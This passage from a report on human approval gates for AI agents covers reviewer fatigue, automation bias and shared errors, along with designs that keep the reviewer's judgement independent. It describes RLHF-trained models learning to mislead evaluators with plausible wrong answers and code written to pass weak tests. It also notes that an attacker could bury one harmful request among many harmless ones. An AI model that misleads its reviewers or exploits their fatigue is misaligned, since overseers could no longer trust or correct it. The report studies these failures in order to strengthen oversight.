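The experiments differ in too many ways to say what caused the gap. Yan's participants had plain descriptions that named the data, the recipient or the sum of money. They made only 18 decisions, at about eight seconds each, and more than a third of the actions were faulty. Anthropic's testers had to pick out one bad command in a longer session. That command was clearly dangerous, while some of Yan's participants may have wanted the lounge pass.

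### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's attention as requests pile up. Reviewers tire, but each uneventful approval also gives them more reason to expect that the next request will be safe, and each prompt interrupts their other work. A practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster.

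The decline may continue over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' proposed code changes in public software projects, covering 11,429 reviews in 2025. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while comments on specific lines of code fell from an average of 1.01 per review to 0.79.

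Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell during those months, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general, and the agents' changes did not become smaller. But all four main agents received updates that year, and the study did not directly measure the quality of their code. If the code improved, reviewers would have good reason to approve more of it and would find less to comment on, so the fall in comments is weaker evidence of inattention than it first appears.

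A visible failure can restore reviewers' attention, though perhaps not for long. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, programmers resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task in which the agent's code had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

If attention runs out, sending more actions to a person could let more faults through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with a reviewer who is perfect for the first C reviews and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to a floor of 20%:

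reliability = the larger of 0.2 and 1 − 0.02 × (reviews beyond C)

With C set at 25 and 125 actions in total, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer was sent every action. When the reviewer was sent only the 64% of actions that an automated guard rated riskiest, 42% of the dangerous ones got through, including those the guard wrongly allowed. An attacker could exploit the reviewer's tendency to miss more when given more to review by hiding one harmful request behind many harmless ones.

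In the simulation, more review can make a system less safe, but that result follows from the assumed fatigue curve. Nobody fitted the curve to real reviewers, and Anthropic's figures suggest a different shape, in which reviewers start by catching about 17% of faulty actions rather than 100%. Overwork can lower a 17% catch rate much less than a 100% one, so the best number of requests for a real team could be quite different from the simulation's.

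### Rare faults

People also miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner published an experiment in which volunteers searched cluttered images for a tool. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. In a study published in 2013, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms that showed cancer into the normal workload of a breast-screening service, where few mammograms show cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When radiologists read the same images in a test set where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

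Part of the explanation is that people who rarely find anything stop searching sooner. They also demand stronger evidence before they object, and this can be perfectly rational. In the payments example, a missed fault costs $200 and holding up a sound payment costs $10. With 190 faulty payments and 9,810 sound ones, a clerk who wanted to minimise the company's losses should stop a payment only if what the clerk sees is more likely in a faulty payment than in a sound one by a factor of at least:

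(10 ÷ 200) × (9,810 ÷ 190) = 2.6

If the agent improved until it made only 20 faults a month, the factor would rise to 25. A suspicion that justified a phone call before would no longer justify one, and the clerk would rightly let a larger share of the remaining faults through. In practice, then, the clerk would probably become worse at catching faults as the agent improved. The calculation in the earlier example left this out and treated the clerk's work as unchanged.

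It is less clear how strongly this applies to permission prompts, which people read rather than search. In Yan's experiment, one group saw 18 requests, seven of them faulty. For a second group of 44 people, a model automatically allowed eight of the harmless actions, so seven of the remaining ten requests were faulty. The second group approved 46% of the faulty actions, no better than the first group's 40%. But faults were common in both groups, and the effect in visual search is strongest when targets are very rare. A more relevant test would use an agent that prepares one faulty action in a thousand.

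### Disagreement about what counts as faulty

A catch rate also depends on who decides which actions are faulty. Turan collected 125 actions that a coding agent might take, many of them deliberately borderline, and had three reviewers sort them into safe, needing approval, and forbidden. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52. This statistic corrects for agreement that would arise by luck:

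kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 0 means the reviewers agreed no more than chance would predict, and 1 means they agreed on everything. Their score of 0.52 is about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. However, all three reviewers were language models told to play a cautious person, a pragmatic person and a strict rule-follower. The pragmatic one rated 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. This shows that a safety rating can depend heavily on a reviewer's attitude to risk, but it doesn't show how much real people disagree.

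Yan's results give better evidence on that. Of the 34 people who judged every action, 12 let the assistant read their recent bank transactions, 30 let it phone the airport to confirm a flight, and seven let it post publicly that they were travelling. Yan counted all of these approvals as failures to block, because the actions went beyond the assigned task. Some were probably lapses of attention, but others may have been decisions that the person would defend. A company therefore has to decide which actions its reviewers should refuse before it can measure how many they miss.

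### Cigna's batches of denials

Some reviews are too quick for the reviewer to exercise any judgement. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023), in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims*, reported on a system called PxDx at the American health insurer Cigna. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors used PxDx to deny more than 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied about 60,000 claims in a single month.

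In this case the prepared action was a denial, and the doctor released it by signing. Former employees told the reporters that the doctors did not see patients' records. The figures do not show how many denials were wrong, so nobody can calculate a miss rate from them. But doctors who don't see the records can't catch mistakes that only the records would reveal.

Cigna disputes this account. It called the article "misleading and inflammatory" and argued that the resulting lawsuits misunderstood how and when it used the process, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. In its *Answer to Plaintiffs' Third Amended Complaint* (2025), Cigna also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

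In the patients' California case against Cigna, the court dismissed all the plaintiffs' claims for benefits under their health plans in March 2025, along with other claims by three of them. Two plaintiffs remained by August 2026, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026). On 30 October they asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*). The court has not yet decided whether Cigna's reviews broke the law.

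### False assurance and misplaced blame

Critics argue that a reviewer who catches little can be worse than no reviewer. The legal and policy scholar Ben Green argued this in 2022 after surveying 41 policies calling for human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them. The policies nevertheless make a flawed system look safe enough to adopt and let the agencies and vendors responsible for it shift accountability onto the staff who operate it.

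The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called the person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame for an accident and protect the technology's reputation, even if the operator had little control over what happened. If a forged invoice gets past the payments clerk, the company's records will show that the clerk approved it, but may not show that the clerk had 58 seconds and no way to check the account number.

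*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses "fictional human oversight" to describe arrangements in which the reviewer cannot in practice judge independently. Reviewers may not notice this. Participants in Yan's experiment reported a strong sense of control under all three permission systems, including one in which most of the unrequested actions went ahead.

Whether a weak gate does harm depends on how the company responds to having it. Suppose the gate catches a share c of faulty actions, and that confidence in it leads the company to give the agent more work, so that the agent prepares k times as many faulty actions. The number that escape is then k × (1 − c) times what it would have been without the gate. The gate makes things worse if

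k > 1 ÷ (1 − c)

If reviewers catch 13.6% of faulty actions, as Anthropic's testers did, the agent would have to prepare only 16% more faulty actions to cancel the benefit of review. If they catch 60%, as in Yan's study, it would have to prepare two and a half times as many as before. False assurance is therefore most dangerous where a company wrongly believes its reviewers are good.

One reply is that this is a reason to test gates rather than abandon them. Kasneci and Kasneci propose that organisations measure how many planted errors their reviewers detect and how long they spend on each case, and confirm that reviewers have the expertise, evidence and authority to object. Green would similarly require an agency to show that oversight works before relying on it. Disagreement remains about what should happen when a gate fails the test. Green would not let the presence of a reviewer justify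 a system that is otherwise too dangerous to use, whereas a company that already depends on its agent will be tempted to keep both the agent and the gate.

A second reply is that poor results on a stream of routine prompts do not show that people would review a few important decisions badly. Despite its testers' results, Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice is reasonable if such changes are rare enough for the user to study each one and understand its effects. But the evidence for it is indirect, because the testers also failed to stop most of the dangerous commands they saw early in a session.

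Defenders can also point out that a gate keeps authority with a person even if it catches few faults. But the clerk's signature then shows only who authorised the payment. A company could separately record what the clerk saw and how long the clerk had to review it, and take responsibility for faults the clerk had no realistic chance of finding. That would answer much of Elish's objection, though the company could then no longer blame the clerk for those faults, which is one attraction of having someone else sign.

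## How a reviewer comes to share the agent's mistakes

Some payments are hard for anyone to judge, and that alone can lead an agent and a clerk to make mistakes on the same ones. A company's review process can increase this overlap. The clerk may know only what the agent passed on, see the agent's answer before forming an opinion, or follow the same mistaken instruction. The agent's training may have removed mainly the faults that people notice, leaving those a clerk is more likely to miss. The clerk may also rely on an AI assistant that resembles the agent.

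Little of the evidence on these causes comes from agent actions. Accident reports provide evidence on missing information, but most of the other evidence comes from hospitals and from experiments with code and written answers. Applying it to a review gate takes some inference.

### Seeing only the agent's account

Suppose a supplier invoices the company for 400 machine parts at $46 each, delivers 300, and emails to say that the other 100 are delayed. The agent overlooks the email and prepares the full payment of $18,400 instead of $13,800. The clerk's screen shows the supplier, the amount and a note that the invoice matches the purchase order. The clerk can confirm that all of this is correct and still release the payment, because the screen doesn't show that 100 parts haven't arrived.

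An agent that overlooks an email when it prepares a payment will usually leave the email out of its summary too, since both come from the same reading of the file. The summary is therefore likely to be least complete for the payments that most need checking.

Suppose that the clerk can't detect a quarter of the agent's faults from the screen, and misses 15% of the rest. The clerk's miss rate is then:

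0.25 + 0.75 × 0.15 = 36%

That means about 69 escapes from 190 faults, as many as in the earlier example where the clerk struggled with unusual payments. The equation has the same form as the one nuclear engineers use for dependence, but here the degree of dependence is the share of faults that the clerk cannot see. Better training could prevent at most 21 of the 69 escapes, and the other 48 will continue until the clerk gets more information.

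Extra documents help only if they are not the ones that misled the agent. If the agent attaches a forged letter to the payment, the clerk will find that the account number in the letter matches the one on the payment and may feel reassured.

People can't react to facts they don't have, but it is much less clear how often reviewers at review gates lack facts they need. Zhong and colleagues found 31 such cases among real accidents with coding agents, but users who never learned what a prompt had omitted could not have reported the omission.

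### Seeing the answer first

Priming means giving a checker information that suggests what the check should find. A check is primed if the checker has heard the first party's answer, and independent if the checker works out the answer without it.

A clerk asked to release $18,400 to an account ending in 4471 will tend to look for those digits, find them on the supplier's letter and stop. If the clerk is instead asked which account the company should pay, they have to look it up, and might start with the company's own records. Most review gates prime the reviewer, as in the first case, because the action presented for approval already contains the agent's answer.

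When an answer comes from a machine, the reviewer may also trust it too much. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, defines automation bias as the tendency to accept automated recommendations while disregarding contradictory information, an idea it traces to aviation research. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two types of error that result, commission and omission. A clerk makes an error of commission by releasing a payment that the agent recommended, despite knowing that the buyer is in dispute with the supplier. Overlooking a duplicate invoice because the agent didn't flag it is an error of omission.

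Hospitals have the most experience with primed checks between people. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and Raban, 2021), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses of medicine at a children's hospital in Sydney. For most drugs, the hospital required a second nurse to check the dose independently and told nurses not to share details beforehand. Of the 3,563 doses that needed an independent check, only 36 received one, while 3,296 received a primed check and 231 received an incomplete check or none.

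The required checks made no detectable difference to the error rate. Nurses made 72 errors per 100 doses with a second check and 71 without. An error was any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy. Westbrook and colleagues found no reliable effect after adjusting for differences between nurses, patients and conditions, but their estimate was uncertain enough that a modest benefit remains possible. Each check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes.

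Nurses also double-checked 416 doses when the policy did not require it, and the error rate for these was lower, at 29 per 100 doses compared with 37. Nearly all of these checks were primed too. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask for one, so a primed check may be useful when somebody is unsure and wants a second opinion. If a gate requires approval for every action, the reviewer can't tell from a request whether the agent is unsure.

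The study could not show whether independent checks work better, because nurses made only 43 of them. It was also observational, so the doses that nurses checked may have differed from those they didn't in ways the adjustment did not account for.

A randomised simulation by Douglass and colleagues, which Westbrook and colleagues describe, is more encouraging about second checks in general. Intensive care and emergency nurses worked through a scenario with planted errors. Seven of the 21 pairs told to double-check caught the error (33%), compared with two of the 22 pairs told to use a single check (9%). Most pairs therefore missed it even with a second check. With so few pairs, chance could explain the difference, though four of the single-check pairs double-checked anyway, which may have made the difference look smaller than it was.

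*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a systematic review, found 13 studies. Of the three good-quality studies, one found fewer errors with double-checking, one found no association, and one measured only whether staff followed the policy. Only three of the 13 reported whether and how they distinguished primed checks from independent ones. The hospital evidence shows that a routine second check can achieve very little, but it doesn't prove that priming is the reason.

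### Clinicians given wrong advice by AI

Studies of doctors who use AI address the question more directly, because some compare the same kind of decision with and without the AI's answer. The best comparison is in Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients whose conditions were deliberately hard to diagnose. An AI assistant listened to every consultation and produced diagnoses, but doctors saw these diagnoses in only about half of the cases, chosen at random.

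When the assistant was wrong and the doctor could see its suggestions, the doctor's first diagnosis matched the assistant's wrong one in 29 of 51 cases (57%). When the assistant was wrong but its suggestions were hidden, the two still matched in 19 of 47 cases (40%). The difference of about 17 percentage points is an estimate of how much seeing the suggestions increased matching, but it could be due to chance (P = 0.09). One author works for the company that makes the assistant.

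Most of the 29 matches would probably have occurred without automation bias, though it would have been easy to blame the bias for all of them if the study had lacked the hidden condition. The assistant's only source of information was the conversation, so if a doctor forgot to ask about a symptom, the assistant lacked that fact too.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial held in Pakistan in 2025, found a larger effect. Forty-four doctors, all with 20 hours of training in how to use and question AI, diagnosed six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. One group received sound recommendations for all six cases, while the other received recommendations with serious errors, planted by the researchers, for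 three of them. The group given the errors averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other group.

If those averages cover all six cases, and the sound recommendations worked equally well in both groups, the loss on the three flawed cases was about twice the overall gap. But no group worked without recommendations, so the trial measures how much worse bad advice is than good advice, and some of that gap comes from losing helpful advice.

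The same problem affects an experiment on mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists saw suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* makes clear that the higher figures are for reading with correct advice, not for reading without advice. The first ten suggestions were always correct, to build the radiologists' trust. A run of good payments might build a clerk's trust in the same way.

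| Study | What counts as an error | Comparison condition | With wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cusacovich and colleagues | First diagnosis matches the AI's wrong one | 40.4% (wrong advice hidden) | 56.9% |
| *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* | First-choice diagnosis is wrong | 9.5% (sound advice) | 23.9% (half the advice wrong) |
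| Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced readers | Wrong rating of a mammogram | 17.7% (sound advice) | 54.5% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced readers | Wrong rating of a mammogram | 20.3% (sound advice) | 80.2% |

*AISIM*, which also compared readers with and without the tool, found a similar effect. When all three of the AI's top suggestions were wrong, readers who used the tool had 3.8 times the odds of matching it compared with readers who didn't, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 8.8. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found 13 studies that separated correct from incorrect advice. Incorrect advice often made performance worse, although experts and more self-confident clinicians were less likely to follow it.

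The way a model presents its answer may also affect how often reviewers repeat its mistakes. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 cases each, alone or with one of three forms of advice from GPT-4. When the model was wrong, radiologists who saw a single diagnosis followed it 25% to 31% of the time, while those who saw a ranked list of five followed its wrong first entry 63% to 80% of the time. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed the wrong answer 30% of the time and had the best overall accuracy, 12 percentage points above those with no advice.

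This suggests that an explanation can help a reviewer find a fault, at least when the reviewer also has the evidence. The radiologists could check the reasoning against the scan, but a clerk who sees only the agent's summary has nothing to check it against. The figures are also uncertain, because each format produced only four to seven wrong diagnoses, and some of the radiologists would have made the same mistakes unaided.

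AI advice often does much more good than harm on average. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made 1,300 assessments, then saw the AI's answers and could change their own. They corrected 384 errors and changed only 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. A hospital would reasonably welcome that result, but a reviewer at a gate can reduce harm only by stopping faulty actions, so approving sound actions doesn't make up for following the agent when it is wrong.

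*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in ordinary practice, also found no sign that doctors copied what the chatbot had written. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had received the chatbot's assessments from those of doctors who had not. This is some evidence against wholesale copying, but the test did not look separately at cases where the chatbot was wrong.

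The medical studies make automation bias the best-tested of the five causes, although estimates of its size vary widely. Its effect on approvals of agent actions is still an inference. Ghanem proposes testing it directly by comparing a reviewer's coincident-failure ratio when they see the machine's verdict before making their own judgement with the ratio when they see it afterwards. If the order made no difference, the hypothesis would be wrong.

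### Working from the same instruction

Suppose the company renegotiates the price of its machine parts from $46 to $40, but nobody updates the price list. The agent compares an invoice for 400 parts with the list and prepares a payment of $18,400. The clerk makes the same comparison and releases the payment, and the company overpays by $2,400. The clerk would have reached the same result even without seeing the agent's answer, and even if the check had taken much longer.

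In this case the price list is the specification, the statement of what a correct result is. If it is wrong, a clerk who follows it exactly will miss every fault it causes. The effect of an ambiguous specification is less predictable, because the clerk may interpret it differently from the agent. If the purchasing manual allows a discount for payment "within ten days" without saying when the ten days begin, the agent and the clerk might both count from the invoice date even though the contract counts from delivery. They are especially likely to agree if one reading seems more natural.

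These faults can also be missing from the company's statistics. An auditor who uses the same price list will record the $18,400 payment as correct. The company would then undercount both the agent's faults and the clerk's misses, and its coincident-failure ratio would look better than it should.

Ghanem argues that checking finished work against a specification cannot reveal that the specification itself is wrong. Only someone who knows what the organisation wanted can judge that. The point is a logical one, so it applies to payments as much as to code. If a price list is out of date, a clerk who remembers the new price could catch the error, but only by thinking to question the list.

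The experimental evidence is weaker than it may appear. Ron and colleagues attribute many of the shared failures in their coding-agent experiment to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, and Ghanem cites this as support. But the most common mistake, calculating the wrong circle around three points, came from a clause that was hard rather than ambiguous.

The researchers found one real ambiguity in the specification, which did not say whether programs should measure an angle directly or through its complement. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different answers under the required rounding rule. Programs written by one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, failed for this reason. The experiment could not detect errors in the specification, because the researchers used the specification to decide which answers were correct.

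Even a correct written instruction doesn't prevent a shared mistake if people don't follow it, as Citibank's Revlon payment showed.

### Training that favours faults people miss

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a sample of the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the first model learns to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. Raters mark down a fault only if they notice it. Training can therefore remove obvious faults while leaving hidden ones, and it may reward the model for making a fault harder to see.

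Suppose a company trained its agent on the clerk's decisions. In one month the agent prepares 100 payments with the wrong amount, and the clerk rejects 90 of them. It also prepares 90 payments with the wrong account number, and the clerk rejects nine. The agent then gets ten times as many corrections about amounts as about accounts, and it is rewarded for the 81 payments to wrong accounts that the clerk approved. If training removed every wrong amount and changed nothing else, the share of faulty payments the clerk misses would rise from 48% to 90%. It could rise further if training also taught the agent to write more reassuring notes about account numbers.

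Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human evaluators in an early experiment, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and programming students had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run and test. Training led the evaluators to approve more of the models' work but hardly improved its accuracy.

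The evaluators also missed more of the faults:

| Task | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, rewards based on judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% | 1.6 |
| Questions, rewards based on general preferences between chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% | 1.5 |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% | 1.6 |

These figures cover tasks that the model got wrong both before and after training. The evaluators did not put in less effort, and they spent slightly longer on the later programs. In the programming task, training rewarded programs that passed their two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly written simple tests. Some of the resulting programs were wrong but passed all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote. They also tended to be more tangled, which made faults harder to find by reading. When Wen and colleagues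 rewarded actual correctness instead, the models' wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that the choice of reward mattered, not just the extra training.

Later work cast doubt on part of this evidence. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the model that gave rewards in the question task never saw the passage. It could reward an answer for sounding plausible but could not check it. The model being trained saw only the beginning of each passage, which in about 86% to 88% of cases did not contain enough to determine the answer. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and its main way to earn a reward was to be persuasive.

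Chandna and colleagues reran one version of the question task with the full passage, a newer model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original experiment had shown no improvement. When they cut the passages again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as rewards rose, so the missing text does not fully explain the original result. They did not repeat the part with human evaluators or retrain the programming model, but they found that about 30% of the programming problems were also missing part of their text.

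They dispute the size of the effect and how readily it arises in normal training, but accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. They note that this has happened in commercial systems trained on users' feedback. The corrected experiment also fits this mechanism, since an agent gains less from persuasion when its rater can see the facts and being right is the easier way to a high rating. Nobody has yet measured how training on approvals changes the faults that an agent sends through a review gate.

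### An assistant that resembles the agent

A clerk with 58 seconds per payment may well ask an AI assistant whether a payment looks right. If the assistant uses the same model as the agent, or a similar one, it may misread the invoice the same way the agent did. The clerk may then treat the assistant's answer as confirmation that the agent was right.

Suppose the clerk thinks a payment has a 10% chance of being faulty, and the assistant approves 95% of sound payments. If the assistant also approves 20% of faulty ones, its approval should reduce the clerk's estimate to about 2%. But if it approves 90% of the faults this particular agent makes, the estimate should fall only to 9.5%. A clerk who knows the assistant's general record but not its record on this agent's faults will be much too confident that the payment is sound.

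Ghanem summarises two findings that make this plausible. Panickssery and colleagues found that models used as judges recognise and favour their own outputs, and Goel and colleagues found that such judges favour models similar to themselves. The coding experiments showed that errors also overlap between models from different suppliers, so switching to another supplier's assistant may not be enough to avoid shared mistakes.

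There is less evidence for the human half of the mechanism. Neil Perry and colleagues reported in 2023 that people with an AI coding assistant wrote less secure code than people without one and were more likely to believe it was secure. Ghanem interprets this as people adopting the assistant's assumptions, but the participants were writing code, not reviewing an agent's work. A proper test would give some reviewers an assistant that uses the same model as the agent and others an assistant that uses a different model, then compare how many of the agent's faults each group let through. Until somebody runs that test, this is the least certain of the five causes.

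### Do people and models fail differently?

It is reasonable to expect this overlap to be small, since a model learns from vast amounts of text, while a clerk learns from school, colleagues and years of dealing with suppliers. Ghanem argues that because people and models learn by different processes, from different data and for different purposes, their errors should overlap less than those of two models. One piece of evidence is that tiny alterations to an image can fool many image classifiers, but they affect people much less, and only when people have very little time to look.

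That evidence concerns deliberate attacks on image classifiers, which differ greatly from an agent's ordinary mistakes with invoices. Language models have also learned from what people wrote, including their misconceptions. Ghanem claims only that a person and a model share fewer errors than two models do, and the person and the model could still share enough to weaken a gate.

*Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a study from Singapore, offers some support for the argument. Consultants and an AI system disagreed on 319 readings. The AI was right in 174 and the consultant in 145, so each could catch many of the other's errors. Junior doctors were right in only a third of their disagreements with the AI. However, disagreements can't show how often both were wrong, and those shared errors are the ones that get past review.

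The Madrid consultations allow a rough estimate of that. In the 120 cases where doctors could not see the assistant's suggestions, Cusacovich and colleagues report how often each was right and how often the doctor matched a correct suggestion. If a doctor and the assistant always matched when both were right, the remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Assistant right | Assistant wrong | Total |
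|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 47 | 14 | 61 |
| Doctor wrong | 26 | 33 | 59 |
| Total | 73 | 47 | 120 |

If the doctors' errors were independent of the assistant's, both would have been wrong in about 23 cases. Both were wrong in 33, a coincident-failure ratio of 1.4; the highest possible ratio with these totals is 2.0. In 19 of the 33 cases, the doctor and the assistant chose the same wrong diagnosis. They sometimes failed differently, but a doctor was about twice as likely to be wrong when the assistant was wrong as when it was right.

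Some of this overlap must come from the cases themselves, and some from the assistant hearing only the doctor's conversation. The overlap would probably be smaller if the doctor and the assistant had examined the patient separately. The figures also measure diagnosis, not decisions about whether to release an action. The nearest equivalent for agents is Anthropic's experiment, in which testers did worse on the dangerous commands that an automated check missed than on those it caught. This also suggests some overlap between people and models, though the model there was a checker rather than the agent.

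People can lose whatever independence they started with when they see the machine's answer. By the same subtraction, the doctors in Madrid were right in 14 of the 47 cases (30%) where the machine's wrong suggestion was hidden from them, and in 6 of the 51 cases (12%) where they could see it.

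## Designs that keep the reviewer's judgement independent

The doctors in Madrid resisted wrong suggestions better when they couldn't see them. An obvious remedy is to hide the agent's answer until the reviewer has reached one. But that would not correct an out-of-date price list or supply an email that is missing from the screen. The remedy has to fit the cause:

| Why the clerk misses the fault | Remedy | Main cost |
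|---|---|---|
| The clerk sees the agent's answer first | The clerk records an answer before seeing it | Much of the work happens twice |
| The screen carries only the agent's account | Records made by other software, or the source documents | Complete record-keeping and more reading |
| Both follow the same wrong instruction | Whoever owns the instruction checks it separately | A buyer's or manager's time |
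| Training removed mainly the faults that clerks notice | Train on audited results, not approvals | Slow and expensive audits |
| The clerk's AI assistant resembles the agent | The clerk forms a view before asking, or uses a fixed rule | Slower checks, and rules that cover only some faults |
| Faults are rare, or the clerk is tired | Fewer reviews and planted test faults | Some actions go out unreviewed |

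The last row is about weak review in general, and the others are about shared errors.

### Deciding before seeing the agent's answer

A cognitive forcing function is a design that makes people think before they accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them on 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and chose an ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI recommended an answer and was wrong a quarter of the time. Some participants saw the recommendation immediately, with an explanation. Under the forcing designs, participants had to decide first, click to request the recommendation, or wait 30 seconds for it.

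On tasks the AI got wrong, people working without it found the right ingredient 49% of the time. People who saw its recommendation immediately did so 8% of the time, and those using the forcing designs 27%, so the forcing designs recovered a little less than half of the loss. The three forcing designs did not differ reliably, so this experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a 30-second wait. Participants found the forcing designs more complex. Those who liked or trusted the system more also tended to do worse when it was wrong, so clerks' preferences may be a poor guide to choosing an approval screen.

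Reviewers who judge a case before seeing the machine's answer may still change their judgement once they see it. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people in Spain to judge defendants' guilt from witness statements. In one of the three cases, an AI assessment contradicted the statements. In that case, 66.2% of those who judged before seeing the assessment were right, compared with 36.8% of those who judged afterwards. The first group then saw the assessment, and both groups could confirm or change their judgements. After this step, 43.2% of the first group and 34.2% of the second were right, which is not a reliable difference. A second experiment with 260 people gave the same pattern.

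Few of them had adopted the AI's verdict. They could choose a high, medium or low probability of guilt, and the published counts imply that 32 of the 74 people who judged first ended up at "medium", although the witnesses all pointed the same way. The AI's wrong assessment seems to have made them unsure. A clerk at a gate can't choose a middle option, and an unsure clerk with 58 seconds per payment may well release the payment.

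*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) reports a later experiment with more encouraging results. It compared trainee teachers who answered before seeing an AI's recommendation with trainees who saw it first. The 148 trainees chose a teaching plan and a reason for it in 12 classroom scenarios, and half of the recommendations were misleading. When the advice was misleading, trainees who answered first gave the right final answer 53.5% of the time, compared with 37.3% for those who saw the advice first. When the advice was good, the figures were 65.2% and 66.2%. That difference could easily be chance, though the study was too small to rule out a real loss of accuracy from answering first.

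Here the benefit lasted until the final answer, possibly because the trainees had to fill in a complete answer again at the end, while Agudo and colleagues gave people a button to confirm the AI's assessment. The two experiments differed in many other ways, so this is only a guess.

A gate can avoid the problem by not letting the clerk settle a disagreement alone. The clerk reads the company's own records and enters the account number and amount in blank fields, and the software compares them with the agent's values. If they match, the payment can go out. If they differ, the payment goes to a second person, along with the evidence for both sets of values. Agudo and colleagues also recommend a third party for disagreements between a person and an AI.

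Forensic laboratories have a similar rule, called linear sequential unmasking. An examiner must document the fingerprint from the crime scene before seeing the suspect's. *A Forensic Science-Based Model* (2025) recommends an expanded version for mental health experts who testify in court, because knowing about one's own biases isn't enough to correct them.

Warnings about AI errors are easier to add but less effective. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) had people classify invented tissue samples with help from a biased AI. Participants who read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time followed fewer of its wrong suggestions than those who read that it was right 80% of the time. But in a later experiment, people who were warned and had the AI's help still made more errors than people who worked without the AI.

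Extra effort also doesn't help if it comes after the answer. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people chatted with an assistant that steered them towards poor choices, such as an expensive hotel with a low rating. They went along with the steering 71.7% of the time without a warning, and 53.7% of the time when a warning appeared at the moment of steering. When they also had to write a reply to the warning, the figure was 63.0%, which was not reliably different from having no warning.

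The main drawback of deciding before seeing the agent's answer is the time it takes. If an independent check takes four minutes, checking 10,000 payments a month takes 667 hours, or more than four full-time clerks. Checking only the 1,000 unusual payments this way takes 67 hours. A reviewer can't write a whole program before looking at a coding agent's version, but could list the files the change should touch and then compare that list with the files the agent changed. It is an open question whether such a short prediction protects the reviewer's independence as well as a full answer does.

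### Evidence that the agent did not write

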